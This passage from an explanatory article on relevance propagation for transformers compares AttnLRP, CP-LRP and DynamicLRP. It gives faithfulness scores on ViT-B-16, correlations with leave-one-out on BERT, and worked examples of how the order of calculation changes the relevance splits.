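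In layer normalisation, LRP treats the divisor as a constant, so relevance passes through the division unchanged. Gradient × input would lose nearly all of it. Doubling a token's values also doubles their spread, so the output stays the same, and the derivatives multiplied by the inputs add up to almost zero. The two methods therefore give different results here even when epsilon is tiny.

### AttnLRP on images

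Achtibat and colleagues tested ViT-B-16, a vision transformer with patches of 16 × 16 pixels, on ImageNet. The faithfulness score is again the area between the curves for removing the most and the least relevant parts first:

| Method | Faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Random order | 0.01 |
| Gradient × input | 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 |
| CP-LRP, epsilon rule in linear layers | 2.53 |
| KernelSHAP | 4.71 |
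| CP-LRP, γ-rule in linear layers | 6.06 |
| AttnLRP, γ-rule in linear layers | 6.19 |

(KernelSHAP estimates each part's effect by running the network on many altered copies.)

The choice between the epsilon rule and the γ-rule mattered far more than the treatment of attention. Replacing epsilon with γ in CP-LRP added 3.53 to the score, while AttnLRP's rules for products and softmax added 0.13. Achtibat and colleagues attribute the epsilon rule's low score to noisy gradients, which are also a problem in deep convolutional networks. They call tuning γ crucial for vision transformers. In language models they saw no noise and kept the epsilon rule.

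### One product, two explanations

AttnLRP's product rule breaks implementation invariance. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, prove this with the function x_1·x_2·x_3 for inputs of 2, 3 and 4, whose output is 24:

| Order of calculation | x_1 | x_2 | x_3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (x_1·x_2)·x_3 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| x_1·(x_2·x_3) | 12 | 6 | 6 |

The factor that is multiplied in last gets half the relevance, and the other two share the rest. Achtibat and colleagues' general formula for products, applied to all three factors at once, would give each of them 8. A program that handles one multiplication at a time never applies the formula that way.

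You et al. also built two small attention networks without softmax to classify handwritten digits. The networks had the same weights and computed the same function, but did their multiplications in a different order. Their AttnLRP heatmaps had a correlation of 0.79, while their integrated gradients heatmaps were identical. Ordinary transformers apply softmax between the two multiplications, which prevents this reordering, so the experiment demonstrates the flaw but doesn't show how much it affects real vision transformers.

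### Comparison with leave-one-out

A leave-one-out score is the change in the output when one input is removed. Setting a pixel to zero in the small-network examples gave such a score. Computing these scores requires a separate run of the network for every input, which is slow for images. LRP could approximate them with less computation.

You et al. tested how good the approximation is for the language model BERT on two sets of film reviews, SST (single sentences) and IMDB (longer texts).

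| Method | SST, correlation with leave-one-out | IMDB, correlation with leave-one-out | SST, removal test | IMDB, removal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |

(The removal test is the gap between removing the least and the most relevant words first.)

Skipping the softmax more than doubled the correlation on SST but made almost no difference on IMDB. The gain came mainly from the middle and later layers. You et al. suggest that the softmax rule fails when the attention inputs are large but similar. The weights are then nearly equal, and the effect of a small change is a poor guide to the effect of removing a word.

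The result favours CP-LRP for predicting the effect of removing single words. It is weaker evidence about which method is more faithful, since AttnLRP did slightly better on the SST removal test. Leave-one-out also misses inputs that can substitute for one another, because removing just one of them may not change the output. Both sets of results come from text, and the correlations could be quite different on images because neighbouring patches often contain similar information.

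### Rules for individual operations

Most LRP software assigns rules to whole layers, so each new type of layer needs new code. In *Always Keep Your Promises*, Lee and Millan Arias (2025) instead assign rules to basic operations such as addition and matrix multiplication. Their program, DynamicLRP, has rules for 47 operations. These rules covered 31,440 of the 31,465 steps in 15 networks for images, text and sound.

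The main technical difficulty is that LRP needs the individual terms of a sum to split the relevance among them, but training software doesn't store them. It stores only what it needs to compute derivatives, and the derivative of a sum doesn't depend on its terms. DynamicLRP postpones the split, continues back through the network until it finds stored activations, and recomputes the missing terms from those.

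It splits additions by absolute size, which makes the heatmap depend on the order of addition. Suppose a network adds 3, −2 and 1, and the sum of 2 has a relevance of 2:

| Order of addition | By absolute size | LRP-0 |
|---|---|---|
| (3 − 2) + 1 | 0.6, 0.4 and 1 | 3, −2 and 1 |
| 3 + (−2 + 1) | 1.5, 0.33 and 0.17 | 3, −2 and 1 |

The signed split gives the same result in both cases. This matters most in networks with many skip connections, where each block adds another term to a running sum.

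On ViT-B-16, DynamicLRP and AttnLRP both scored 1.46 on a removal test, compared with 0.10 for integrated gradients and about zero for gradient × input. These scores are on a different scale from Achtibat and colleagues' scores. The tie is unsurprising because Lee and Millan Arias deliberately copied much of AttnLRP's setup, including the γ-rule, though they skipped the softmax. On VGG-16, DynamicLRP scored 1.77, against 1.69 for Zennit. They give no margin of error for that difference, and VGG-16 has no skip connections, so it can't show whether splitting relevance by absolute size works well for skip connections. Their text and table captions are also inconsistent about which images they used for which network. The results show that general-purpose code can match specialised code on these tests, but not that its rules are better.

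*HiLRP* (2026), a newer method for vision transformers, also holds the attention weights fixed and uses the γ-rule in linear and convolutional layers. Before computing a heatmap, it checks every normalisation layer whose statistics depend on the input and stops if any lacks its LRP rule.

Researchers now also run LRP-style backward passes in language models. Achtibat and colleagues used one to find neurons that influence a model's next word. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses AttnLRP's rules while a model generates its answer, to reduce false statements.
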